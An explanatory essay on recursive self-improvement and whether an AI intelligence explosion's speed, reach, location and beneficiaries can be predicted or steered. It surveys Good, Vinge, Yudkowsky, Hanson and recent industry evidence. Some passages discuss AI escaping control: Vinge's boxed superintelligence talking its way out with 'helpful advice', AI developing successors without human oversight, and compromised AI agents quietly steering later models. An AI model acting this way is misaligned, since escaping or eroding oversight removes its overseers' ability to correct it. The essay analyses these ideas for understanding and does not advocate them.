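# Can the shape of an AI intelligence explosion be predicted or chosen?

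## What is the Singularity, and what would it mean for it to have a shape?

The Singularity, or technological singularity, is a hypothesised period in which technology, driven by greater-than-human intelligence, changes human life beyond recognition. Writers disagree about exactly what defines it. Many expect that if it comes, it will come from artificial intelligence (AI), particularly from AI systems that help build better ones. An *intelligence explosion* is the rapid rise in machine intelligence that might follow once AI systems can do this well.

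### Good's argument

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing, published the argument for an intelligence explosion in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. It takes only a few steps:

1. Call a machine "ultraintelligent" if it far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human being, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
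3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. People designed the first ultraintelligent machine. A machine that can out-design people can therefore design something better than itself, and its successor can do the same again.

Good left the fourth step mostly implicit, and the philosopher David Chalmers later filled it in (Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*). Good concluded that human intelligence would fall far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Chalmers, for one, ends his quotation of the passage just before this condition. The condition changes the meaning a good deal, because the benefit then depends on the machine cooperating before anyone knows how to control it, since the machine has to explain how. Good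 also did not claim to know where the process would lead. He wrote in the paper's abstract that ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones, and asked, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

Chalmers restated the argument with three levels. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His premises are that there will be AI, that AI will lead to AI+, and that AI+ will lead to AI++. Each premise holds only "absent defeaters", by which he means disasters, a lack of inclination, or deliberate prevention. Chalmers also assumes, for simplicity, that intelligence can be measured and compared across very different systems, and he admits that others might deny this.

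Accepting Good's four steps settles little about how the explosion would go. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10% better, which designs one that is 5% better, and so on, with the gain halving each time. Every machine in this endless series improves on its maker, but none is more than 22% better than the first. The steps also don't fix how long each round takes, which could be a week or ten years. Concluding that machines would soon become vastly better requires further premises about the size and timing of the improvements, and most of the disagreement is about those.

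### One word, three claims

The word "singularity" goes back to a conversation with John von Neumann that the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled in 1958, about technology accelerating towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, adopted the word in the early 1980s and made it famous with a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium (Vinge (1993), *The Coming Technological Singularity*). Vinge thought von Neumann still had ordinary progress in mind. But Vinge saw the arrival of superhuman intelligence as the essence of the singularity, whether it came from computers, networks, close links between people and machines, or biology.

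Vinge accepted Good's runaway and added a claim about knowledge: the Singularity is "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Part of his evidence came from fellow science-fiction writers, who kept reaching a point they could not see past when they tried to extrapolate carefully. In an earlier passage, reprinted in Singularity Weblog's *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity*, he remarked that a story set more than a century ahead needs a nuclear war in between to keep its world intelligible.

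By the 2000s people were using the word for several different ideas at once. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk, complained that they were mashing these into "Singularity paste", and Yudkowsky (2007) separated three schools of thought, each with a modest core claim and a much stronger one:

- *Accelerating change.* Technology feeds on itself, so change speeds up and the recent past is a poor guide to how much is coming. In the strong form, progress follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, so that forecasters can say with fair precision when particular inventions will arrive. The inventor Ray Kurzweil is the best-known advocate.
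- *Event horizon.* Minds smarter than ours will make a future stranger than most science fiction. In the strong form, that future is absolutely unpredictable, because predicting such a mind would take a mind at least as smart. This is Vinge's school.
- *Intelligence explosion.* Minds that can improve minds close a feedback loop. In the strong form, each improvement sets off on average more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and the process surges to superintelligence before it meets physical limits. Yudkowsky lists Good and himself here.

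The core claims support each other, but the strong ones conflict. For example, anyone who extends Moore's law (the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) through the arrival of smarter-than-human AI and on to 2099 is making predictions beyond the point where Vinge says prediction fails. They are also assuming that the intelligence explosion won't change the rate of doubling.

Each idea could come true without the others. Computers might go on improving on schedule for another century with people doing all of the design work. People might build one superhuman mind that never manages to improve itself, and still be unable to predict what it would do next. An explosion might also follow decades of stagnation and then proceed along a curve that somebody had predicted. *The Singularity Wars*, a retrospective, gives a real example of this separation in two organisations that had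 almost nothing in common except the word "Singularity". The Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky founded, worked on the dangers of an intelligence explosion. Singularity University, which Kurzweil co-founded, ran courses on fast-moving technologies.

People still confuse these meanings. Sam Altman, the chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, said in July 2026 that "we are now in the singularity", but he also described one long exponential with no decisive tipping point, which sounds more like accelerating change than Good's chain reaction. Other authors distinguish more meanings. Anders Sandberg's *Models of Singularity* (2011), for instance, lists the emergence of superintelligence separately from the explosion.

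In mathematics, a singularity can be a point where a quantity becomes infinite, and one version of the technological Singularity has that form. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of designers' work, and the designers are programs running on the computers they improve. The first doubling takes two years, the second takes one, the third takes six months, and infinitely many fit into four years. Chalmers calls this a *speed explosion* and points out that physics rules out the infinity. Because a machine can think faster without thinking better, a speed explosion is also logically independent of an intelligence explosion.

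### Self-improvement by degrees

*Recursive self-improvement* (RSI) means that AI helps make more capable AI, which in turn contributes more. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes three terms: the singularity is the hypothesised end state, the intelligence explosion is the process that leads there, and RSI is the mechanism that drives it. The system that improves itself can be a single program rewriting its own code, as the name suggests, or a whole company of people and machines. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what exactly the "self" is.

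RSI is a matter of degree. At the low end, AI completes lines of code or helps lay out a chip, and people do everything else. Further up, it writes whole programs to a human specification. At the next level it runs experiments that people have chosen, and above that it proposes the experiments and interprets the results while people review them. At the far end, it does all of the work. Salvaggio reports Anthropic's claim that its Claude models had written 80% of the code the company merged into its software by May 2026. It is hard to say where that puts Anthropic on the scale, since writing code is only part of AI research.

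Automating the last part of the work increases speed disproportionately. If AI did 80% of the work instantly and people did the remaining 20% at their old pace, one step after another, the whole job would go at most five times faster. At 99%, it would go at most a hundred times faster. Human labour stops limiting the speed only when AI does everything, and even then computing power or the time that experiments take may limit it.

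Many authors divide the scale into "weak" and "strong", but they draw the line in different places. Zhang and colleagues follow a classification by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. In weak RSI, a system gets better at its tasks within a fixed framework, with diminishing returns. In strong RSI, it gets better at improving, and they find no deployed system that has convincingly done so. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but writes in a personal capacity, uses the terms differently in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*. His weak recursion is the use of AI as an input to better AI, which he regards as a longstanding practice in the field. His strong recursion is AI controlling the development of its successors with little or no practical human oversight, which he wants governments to prevent. He worries that fear of strong recursion will lead to rules against the weak kind.

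Ball's distinction concerns who is in charge, which can vary independently of how much of the work AI does. An AI system might do nearly all of the research at a laboratory where people still set the goals and could stop the work. A careless laboratory might hand over decisions to a system that is not very good at research.

### Five senses of "shape"

Two intelligence explosions could both fit Good's description and have little else in common. They can differ in at least five respects:

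- *Speed*, or how fast capability rises. One explosion gets from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence (a passage that people in the field call *takeoff*) in six months, and another takes twenty years over it.
- *Height*, or how far capability rises before it levels off. One explosion stalls at machines somewhat better than the best human researchers, while another continues until it nears the limits that physics sets.
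- *Reach*, or which kinds of work and technology the explosion draws in. One improves AI software and little else, while another also transforms chips, factories and medicine.
- *Location*, or where it happens. One takes place inside a single company's data centres, another across hundreds of firms in a dozen countries.
- *Whom and what it serves*. One explosion leaves its benefits and its controls with the public at large, while another, identical in every other respect, leaves them with a handful of owners, or pursues goals that nobody chose.

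Good's condition about docility already concerned the last of these distinctions, and Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) later contrasted a controlled explosion with an uncontrolled one. Yudkowsky's later, longer paper has a section on "local versus distributed" explosions. On reach, Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* separates three feedback loops, in which AI improves software, chip technology, and chip production. If the software loop is powerful enough alone, it produces a software intelligence explosion. Otherwise, an explosion might still occur once AI is also improving chip technology, or once it is improving all three.

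The five senses are distinct, but they affect each other. Forethought expects the software loop to have the shortest delays, because each cycle requires training a new model, and chip production to have the longest, because it requires building factories. An explosion that depends on new factories will therefore probably start more slowly. We can infer something about speed from this, but not whom the explosion would serve. So it is hard to assess a claim that the Singularity is unpredictable, or that humanity ought to choose its course, without knowing which sense the speaker means.

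### Predicting, choosing, and whether to choose

There are three separate questions about the shape of an intelligence explosion: whether anyone can predict it, whether anyone can choose it, and whether anyone should choose it. People often treat an answer to one as an answer to another. For example, a common argument is that nobody can foresee what superintelligence will bring, so there is no use trying to influence it.

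Steering something requires knowing what would happen if one acted in a certain way, and a person can know that without being able to forecast what will in fact happen. Nobody, including the driver, can say where a particular taxi will be at four o'clock tomorrow afternoon, but the driver can still steer it because turning the wheel left takes the car left. It is also possible to predict something without being able to steer it. A printed table gives the time of high tide months ahead, but no one in the harbour can change it.

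A person can also have influence without this knowledge. The nineteenth-century physicist James Clerk Maxwell wrote about "singular points", and Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* recalls his image of a watershed, where an imperceptible deviation settles which of two valleys one descends into, so prediction fails. A walker who can see both valleys can still choose one, but a walker in fog settles the matter with the same step without choosing. Vinge thought competition between nations and firms made the Singularity impossible to prevent, but that people could set its initial conditions, as small things trigger an avalanche. He feared something like the fog, though, because it may not be clear which nudge is the right one.

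An outcome can be predictable and still open to influence, because a forecast can take people's choices into account. One can predict with some confidence that a competent driver will reach the airport because the driver is steering. The Singularity Institute declined to predict whether the intelligence explosion would go well, since there would be no point in intervening if the outcome were predetermined. That is right about predetermined outcomes, but an outcome doesn't have to be predetermined to be predicted.

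Even if people could choose the shape of the Singularity, that would not settle whether they *should*. Vinge imagined a Singularity that people could tailor to their wishes. He would ask that humans become their own successors, and that those who stayed as they were be treated benignly. Even this disturbed him. A mind that lives indefinitely has to keep growing, and he wondered what fellow-feeling it could eventually have with the person it began as. He came to think the new era too different to fit our ideas of good and evil. If he was right, people could have the means to choose and still lack a sound basis for choosing. There is also the problem of who would choose, and on whose behalf.

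The answer to each of the three questions can differ between senses of shape. For example, large data centres take years to build and are hard to hide, so governments may be able to foresee and influence where an explosion happens but have very little idea how high it will go.

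## Does self-improvement have to happen inside a single AI system?

In current AI development, when a company uses one of its models to help build the next, the old model stays as it was. It contributes code, data or experiments, and the company trains a new model with its own *weights* (the numbers, often many billions of them, that fix how a model behaves). This doesn't much resemble the single machine working on itself that people tend to imagine when they hear "self-improving AI". In an interview in Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* (2026), law professor Jonathan Zittrain compares building successive models to asking an AI to make a child, and then asking the child to make a child. He adds that people might also ask each generation to refine the definition of "better", so the later descendants could be quite unlike the original AI.

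The "self" that improves, if there is one, is larger than a single model, but people disagree widely about what it includes. Someone who thinks it is one program will expect the explosion to need only software and to happen wherever that program runs, while someone who includes the whole economy will expect it to happen in many places at once, and perhaps only after more power stations are built.

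### Four pictures of what improves

The oldest picture of AI self-improvement is a single program that rewrites its own code. Yudkowsky called it a *seed AI* and described it as an AI "designed for self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement" (reprinted in Cunningham, 2026, *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*). Each round of improvement would take only as long as the program needed to devise and test a change. The program would need no staff and few suppliers, so whoever controlled it would hold nearly all the power, or the program itself would if nobody did. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) surveys software of this kind and proposes an "RSI Convergence Theory", meant to predict how such systems behave in general. A theory like that is much harder to imagine for a company or an economy.

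Present AI systems are badly suited to being seed AIs. Training sets a language model's weights, and neither the model nor its makers can simply read them to learn how it thinks. This might change. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Dawn of a New AI Paradigm* reports on an MIT study suggesting that AI models could learn to work directly on neural networks' weights, rather than writing training code as human researchers do. But a model that writes weights for a different network isn't rewriting itself.

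AI companies usually picture self-improvement as something the whole company does. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the company's history this way. Until 2023 its staff wrote code and documents on their laptops, as at any other technology company. Then chatbots supplied short snippets, and from 2025 coding agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) wrote and edited whole files. Dean Ball, in FAI's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026), expected the effective workforce of each leading company to grow from a few thousand to tens of thousands within a year or two, and then to hundreds of thousands, most of them AI.

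No AI worker in such a company has to understand its own mind, just as an engineer can design a better computer without understanding neurons. But the company needs a great deal of computing power to train models and run its AI workers. Ball notes in Hyperdimensional that every leading company has enormously increased the amount it uses to run them, so self-improvement can go only as fast as the company can raise capital. The company's owners and managers would hold power for as long as they controlled the AI workers, which isn't guaranteed. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* that these agents have insider access to a company's most sensitive code, data and models. Someone who compromised one of them could quietly influence later models.

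In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler pictured AI as a large collection of services rather than a single self-improving system. Each service would have a bounded task, such as translating a document, designing a circuit or testing a program. Some would help people develop other services, so the collection would keep getting better even though no single service had the task of improving itself. The speed of improvement would depend on how quickly people and firms could build and combine new services, and who held power would depend on who owned the services.

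Part of Drexler's picture has come true. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) describes a ten-billion-dollar industry that sells training exercises to AI companies. To teach a model to handle a cross-border company buyout, for instance, a firm hires a buyout specialist to design a simulated workplace with documents, spreadsheets and criteria for success. AI companies buy such exercises by the thousand. AI agents increasingly help to produce them, so part of the feedback loop now runs through outside firms. But Drexler emphasised specialised services, whereas the AI companies' main products are general models, each of which can translate, write programs and analyse buyouts.

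In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) go further and argue that intelligence itself is social. They draw on their earlier study of two *reasoning models* (models that write out a chain of thought before answering), DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. The models' chains of thought contained something like a debate, with questions and corrections from different perspectives. The researchers amplified this pattern and showed that it contributed to the models' better performance on hard problems. Rewarding correct answers was enough to encourage these debates, which nobody had trained the models to hold.

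Evans and colleagues also argue from history. Language, writing and bureaucracy each increased what people could work out together, without improving anyone's brain. A Sumerian scribe could keep the grain accounts without understanding what they did for the economy. They expect the next explosion to happen the same way, among billions of people and even more AI agents, with intelligence "growing like a city". They want institutions where AI systems with different purposes check each other and people keep some of the roles, because they don't assume that power would balance itself in such a society.

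Their experiment is only weak evidence about where self-improvement has to happen. The debates took place inside single models, and a company could run a million of them in one data centre, so one company could still own a whole society of minds. Such a society may also be less varied than it looks. Salvaggio says that the agents working together today are typically copies with the same training, and he compares a closed loop of them to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. If he is right, a company that relied only on copies of its own model would stop improving until it brought in variety from outside.

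### How much of the supply chain has to join in?

In 2025, Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill of Forethought distinguished three feedback loops, in software, chip technology and chip production. They name three kinds of intelligence explosion according to how many of these loops are needed for progress to sustain itself. A software intelligence explosion needs only the first, an AI-technology intelligence explosion needs the first two, and a full-stack intelligence explosion needs all three.

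| Type | What feeds back into what | Slowest link | Who would hold power by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI finds better algorithms and training methods, which produce better AI on the same chips | Training and testing a new model, which takes weeks or months | One company, or a government that can command it |
| AI-technology | AI also designs better chips, which run more and better AI | Getting a new chip into production, which takes months or years | AI companies together with the firms that design and make chips, in a handful of countries |
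| Full-stack | AI and robots also build the factories and equipment that turn out more chips | Building factories, which takes years, at least to begin with | Many industries and countries, including those that supply energy and materials |

The slowest link sets the pace only if the explosion depends on it. In a full-stack explosion, software work continues while a factory is being built, and the software might improve many times before the factory is finished. But if each burst of software progress fades, the next one may have to wait for more chips, and then the time needed to build the factory matters a great deal. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* adds a limit that applies to all three types. However large the improvements become, capability can't grow towards infinity at a fixed date unless the time each improvement loop takes shrinks rapidly towards zero.

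A whole system can also sustain an explosion when none of its parts could do so alone. Suppose that AI software can't directly improve itself, but every 10% improvement in software improves chips by 15%, and every 10% improvement in chips improves software by 8%. A 10% gain in software then brings a 15% gain in chips, which brings 12% in software, which brings 18% in chips, and the gains in each field keep growing. A researcher who studied only software would correctly conclude that it can't improve itself, but would miss the explosion. Davidson and three co-authors analyse a network of this kind in a 2026 paper that Cunningham quotes. In their model, innovations in one research sector speed up innovation in others, and growth becomes explosive if the combined feedback loops are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

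Rapid growth may not even require machines to improve themselves. The economists Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek distinguish machines that improve themselves from machines that only replicate themselves. They argue that economic growth would rise dramatically if machines did all the work of production, including producing more machines. Automating research would speed this up, but might not be enough to cause it alone. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect something like a century's technological progress in a decade once AI can meaningfully substitute for human researchers, even if there is no software feedback loop and computing power stops growing. Showing that software can't sustain its own improvement would therefore rule out only one of several routes to very rapid change.

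The type of explosion affects who can block it. One Dutch firm, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, so an AI company that needs better chips needs ASML's cooperation and perhaps the Dutch government's permission. In a software explosion, the company could do without both as long as its software kept improving on the chips it already had. It might then use its lead to buy or outcompete the rest of the supply chain. Most of the power could therefore stay with the company where the explosion began, even if many industries eventually became involved.

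### Could one project outrun the rest of the world?

Robin Hanson, an economist, and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this at length in 2008 on a blog they shared. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange. ("Foom" is slang for a single AI's sudden, enormous rise in ability.) Hanson accepted that AI would help to improve AI, and thought the world economy might come to double every month or even every week. But he expected this growth to spread across much of the world, while Yudkowsky thought one project could go from unremarkable to unstoppable before anyone else caught up.

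Hanson's best argument is that innovation consists mostly of small improvements made in many places, and that any one project borrows far more than it invents. Suppose a project makes 2% of the world's improvements in AI, keeps them secret and uses everybody else's. It then has 100% of the improvements and its rivals have 98%, which isn't much of a lead. To have twice as many as its rivals, it would have to make half of the world's improvements. He also gave the example of Douglas Engelbart's laboratory, which invented the computer mouse in the 1960s and used its own tools to improve those tools. The laboratory didn't take over the world, and other people took up its ideas.

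Yudkowsky's best reply is that Engelbart's tools didn't change the engineers' brains. People have improved their tools, institutions and knowledge for thousands of years, but the brain that makes the discoveries has hardly changed. An AI that improved its own thinking would improve the source of all its later improvements, and its share of the world's innovation could rise from 2% to half very quickly. He called this strong recursion, and *Seq Rerun Sustained Strong Recursion* summarises his view that it affects growth far more than other mechanisms do. Yudkowsky thinks the past is a poor guide because brains have hardly changed, whereas Evans and colleagues take the same fact as evidence that intelligence grows through society.

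The AI industry of 2026 looks more like Hanson's account than a clever program in somebody's basement. Several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have models of broadly comparable ability. Training these models takes huge clusters of computers, which depend on a long chain of suppliers. Anthropic trains and runs its Claude models on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, according to a company video that Willison (2026) transcribed. Google is also one of Anthropic's main competitors. Improvements can also spread through the firms that sell training exercises.

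Other features of the industry fit Yudkowsky's view better. Hanson had expected AI builders to share and trade parts of their systems, but the leading companies mostly sell access to finished models and keep their best training methods secret. Salvaggio notes that when METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic removed the most useful evidence from the published report because it might have helped other companies. Companies also use their best models before they sell them. Willison (2026) observes that OpenAI's daily spending on AI per researcher rose from roughly $150 in July 2026 to about $600 by late August. His best guess is that staff had gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra, which would mean they had it about five weeks before the public did.

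Five weeks is a short lead, but the advantage a lead brings depends on how fast capability is growing. If a rival follows the leader's path exactly, three months behind, the leader is about 19% more capable when capability doubles every year, and eight times as capable when it doubles every month. An explosion could therefore turn the same short lead into an enormous advantage, so how close the leading companies are today is weaker evidence for Hanson than it might seem. However, the leader would have to keep its methods secret for those three months while buying chips and data from firms that also supplied its rivals. Those rivals would also have large AI workforces, if Ball's forecast is right for all of the leading companies.

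Hanson's view therefore better describes how people have built AI so far. Yudkowsky's claim was about what would happen once AI did most of the research itself, so evidence from today's industry can't refute it. The main open question is how much of a leading company's progress comes from its own AI workers and how much from what it buys or copies. If the share from its AI workers grows large and its methods stay secret, one company could get far ahead of the others.

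### What should count as recursive self-improvement?

In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. People who accepted this figure still disagreed about whether recursive self-improvement had begun. Ball, in Hyperdimensional, suspected that human researchers were doing most of the specifying, following objectives set by human managers, and concluded that this was weak recursion. He compared it to smiths using iron to make more iron, and to railways carrying the materials for more railways. He saw almost no evidence of strong recursion, which he thinks has never happened in any technology.

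In June, Anthropic defined recursive self-improvement as an AI system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and said it was not there yet. Woodhouse, in *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming*, took the same doubling to mean that Anthropic had largely met its own definition, but a doubled pace of progress doesn't meet it. Woodhouse may have had in mind a different threshold, the "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI" described in Anthropic's safety policy, which the company had told prospective investors it might soon reach. That threshold concerns the speed of progress and doesn't specify how much the AI does on its own.

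Many more definitions are available. Cunningham collected terms for these ideas from 1965 onwards and found that writers coin most of them once and nobody reuses them. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, distinguishes a "maximalist" version, in which AI designs its own successor, from a "prosaic" one, in which AI companies' productivity speeds up and the gains compound. *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?* separates "easy" RSI, in which AI researchers replace human ones and develop better AI, from "hard" RSI, in which an AI changes its own design while keeping its memories and goals. These definitions give different verdicts on the same state of affairs:

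| Definition | Met by November 2026? |
|---|---|
| AI systems help train their successors (Willison) | Yes |
| Productivity at AI companies speeds up, and the gains compound (Clark's prosaic version) | Partly: METR estimates a speed-up, but nobody has shown that it will keep compounding |
| AI researchers replace the human ones ("easy" RSI) | No |
| AI designs and develops its successor fully autonomously (Anthropic) | No publicly known case, according to Sarma and colleagues |
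| An AI redesigns itself and keeps its memories and goals ("hard" RSI) | No publicly known case |

Two people who use different rows can expect all the same events in the next two years and still give very different probabilities for "RSI by 2028". One might say 100%, because RSI has already happened by their definition, while the other says 5%.

A definition can also include the forecast. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, accepts that recursive self-improvement (RSI) has no exact starting moment, but finds it useful to speak of a point at which it has clearly begun. Part of what he means is that progress is accelerating and that we should expect it to keep accelerating through what would once have been many years' worth of progress. It's reasonable to want a name for this, but anyone who agrees that RSI has begun in this sense has already agreed that an explosion is likely,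 so the label can't serve as evidence for one. Showing that RSI has begun in Willison's sense doesn't show that it has begun in Mowshowitz's, which would require evidence that progress will keep accelerating.

Ball's categories have a similar effect because only one of them has historical precedents. If the present acceleration is weak recursion, it belongs with iron and railways, which people managed to live with, whereas strong recursion has no precedent. Yet Ball thinks even weak recursion could increase AI capabilities over the next year or so faster than anything seen before, which is very different from how railways spread. He also uses "strong recursion" both for AI that *can* develop its successor by itself and for people *letting* it do so unsupervised. If AI had this ability but managers still approved each step, taking only an afternoon each time, only the first description would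 fit, and progress might be nearly as fast as without them.

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) covers systems ranging from those that revise their own answers to those that do AI research. It treats every such loop as a claim that "some signal can substitute for human judgment". For a coding task, the signal might be whether the program passes its tests. It is much less clear what signal could identify a research question worth a year's work. This suggests a more useful way to examine a particular case, which is to ask what signal could replace human judgment in each part of the research process. The answers show where people are still needed, without first settling what counts as RSI.

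Forecasters can do something similar for AI research as a whole. Ajeya Cotra, in a 2026 essay that Cunningham quotes, defines three milestones by imagining a field that loses its people or its AI. AI reaches "adequacy" when the field could barely keep going without people. It reaches "parity" when losing the AI would slow progress more than losing all the people, and "supremacy" when removing the people would make the field more productive. Nobody is likely to run these experiments in full, so the answers would have to be estimates. But the milestones are the same whether the AI is one program, a company's workforce or thousands of services around the world, and a forecaster can predict when AI will reach each one without assuming anything about what happens next.

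## Can people predict what minds smarter than their own will do?

By Cotra's test, AI reaches supremacy when a research field would do better without its people. After that, systems more capable than the forecasters would make many of the decisions the forecasters were trying to predict, and Vinge thought forecasting would then break down. He had met this problem early in his career, when he wanted to write a story about the first human with amplified intelligence. When he tried something similar, the editor John Campbell rejected it, writing, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." *Vingean uncertainty*, an article in Arbital, an online reference work on AI safety, reprints his account.

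### The argument and its weak premise

Vinge's argument has roughly these steps:

1. Technology will produce minds much more intelligent than any human.
2. The decisions of those minds will shape most of what happens.
3. Nobody can predict what a mind will do without being at least as intelligent as that mind.
4. So people can't predict the decisions that will shape most of what happens.
5. A model of the future is useless if it can't predict those decisions, so people's models of the future will fail.

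The third premise follows Yudkowsky's wording of Vinge's view, but Vinge himself relied more on analogies. In his 1993 paper, he distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind running very fast, from "strong superhumanity", a better kind of mind altogether. He imagined running a dog's mind at high speed and asked whether a thousand years of dog life would produce any human insight. If strongly superhuman minds are to people as people are to dogs, the third premise seems to hold.

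The premise that people can't predict what a smarter mind will do is still the weak one, because "what a mind will do" can mean either its particular actions or their results. A patient with no medical training can predict that a surgeon will remove her appendix, but not where the surgeon will cut. If the premise is about particular actions, it is roughly true, but step 5 doesn't follow, because many useful models of the future don't need to include them. If the premise is about results, it would support step 5, but it is false, because the patient can predict the result.

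People can sometimes predict even the particular actions of a smarter mind. For example, a superintelligence that wanted to answer "What is 2 + 2?" correctly would say 4. Arbital notes that in a very simple, closed game, people may already know the best way to play, so no opponent can surprise them by playing better.

Vinge himself predicted that nobody could safely lock up a superhuman mind. He asked readers to imagine being a prisoner whose jailers think a million times more slowly. One week for the jailers would give the prisoner about 19,000 years to plan. Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner could get out by offering "helpful advice", and he could predict that result without knowing what the advice would be.

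### The 1998 exchange

In 1998 Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea, and 13 did, according to *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. In his reply, Vinge remarked that most of his earlier critics had doubted that machines could ever equal human minds. These commentators more often objected to his claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable.

Vinge compared people trying to understand superhuman minds to goldfish trying to understand people. Hanson answered that goldfish fail because they can't understand anything abstract, not because people are so far ahead of them. He argued that people have general language and can reason abstractly, so a greater mind could explain new ideas to them, even if only slowly. He added that groups of people already run systems too complex for any one person to understand.

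This is a good reply to the claim that people couldn't understand greater minds, but a weaker reply to the claim that people couldn't predict what those minds would do. A student can often follow a proof that she could never have found. Similarly, if people understand a superintelligence's plan only after it explains the plan, they haven't predicted it.

The programmer Hal Finney (1998) pointed out that even insects predict people in a limited way. His example is butterflies, which avoid all large animals. This works reasonably well, since some people do try to catch butterflies. People might likewise predict simple things about greater minds without following their thoughts. But a simple model that is right most of the time can still miss the most serious dangers. A butterfly's model of people leaves out insecticide, which is a far greater danger to insects than people with nets.

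Other commentators looked for limits that apply to any mind. The physicist Michael Nielsen observed that prediction doesn't require certainty, only grounds for thinking some futures more likely than others. For example, special relativity implies that anyone who could signal faster than light could also send messages into the past, so a superintelligence very probably can't do either. People can also find new limits without new physics. In 1982 two groups proved that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, using only principles physicists had known since the 1920s.

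AI Impacts, a research group, uses pinball to illustrate a limit on prediction. Any uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball bounces off a disk. After twelve bounces it has grown about 240 million times, enough to turn the width of an atom into a couple of centimetres. No mind could predict the ball's path for longer than that, because nobody can measure its starting position more precisely than an atom's width. But a clever player who can catch the ball after every second bounce doesn't need to predict that far. Such limits rule out some things a smarter mind might do, but leave a vast number open. Nielsen himself wasn't sure that people could say much about how social, political and economic institutions would evolve.

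The philosopher Max More argued from economics that a superintelligence would need money and the cooperation of others to change the world. It would therefore have to work mostly at the pace of slower organisations, so he expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He made an exception for a world that already had advanced robots and nanotechnology. Vinge thought superhuman minds would soon have their own infrastructure and wouldn't depend much on anyone else. More's prediction therefore depends on the assumption that a superintelligence would go on needing people.

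Competition might also make greater minds more predictable. The philosopher Nick Bostrom expected that if many of them competed, people could predict some of their behaviour from considerations of economic rationality. Selection can also make them more predictable. Suppose there are a thousand superhuman minds with different plans, and ten of them put all their effort into copying themselves. If the copiers double in number every year and the others stay as they are, the copiers will be in the majority within seven years. People can predict this without understanding any of the minds. But these predictions require many competitors, because a single dominant mind would face no such pressure, and Bostrom suspected that there might not be many.

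Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson and fell back on a milder claim, that superhuman minds would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past. He had also come to take seriously the idea that the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a person, but with extraordinarily good intuition. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, found the milder claim hard to object to. Vinge still intuitively favoured the stronger claim, though. In a 2008 interview presented in Orban's *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, he again used the goldfish analogy and said that he was more doubtful than most people about seeing past the Singularity.

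The milder claim allows a good deal of forecasting. Progress could be less understandable than ever before and still be predictable in some respects.

### What Yampolskiy's proof rules out

Yampolskiy turned the third premise into a proof by contradiction in *Unpredictability of AI* (2020). Suppose a person could accurately predict every decision a superintelligence would make. That person could make the same decisions, and would therefore be as intelligent as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person, so nobody can predict all of its decisions.

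The Arbital article *Vinge's Principle* makes the same argument about Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who knew exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by making those moves. The article adds the condition "without machine aid", which Yampolskiy's proof also needs. Someone with a copy of an AI system might be able to run it in advance on the same inputs and see its decisions, without becoming more intelligent.

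The word "all" is just as important, because the proof shows only that unaided prediction must fail somewhere. The proof would still hold if a person correctly predicted 999 of a superintelligence's next thousand decisions and got one wrong. It doesn't establish how often predictions will fail or whether the failures will matter. A single failure might be serious, since one unexpected move can decide a chess game, but showing this requires a separate argument.

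The proof also concerns a system's actions rather than their results. Yampolskiy calls a system unpredictable if people can't precisely and consistently predict which actions it will take to achieve its objectives, even if they know those objectives. He accepts that statistical forecasts can do better than chance.

The proof does rule out making AI safe by having people work out, unaided, everything a superintelligence would do and check for anything dangerous before switching it on. People would need some other reason to trust it, such as an understanding of how it makes decisions. Deep Blue's programmers, for example, couldn't foresee its moves, but they knew how it searched through possible games and that it was searching for ways to win.

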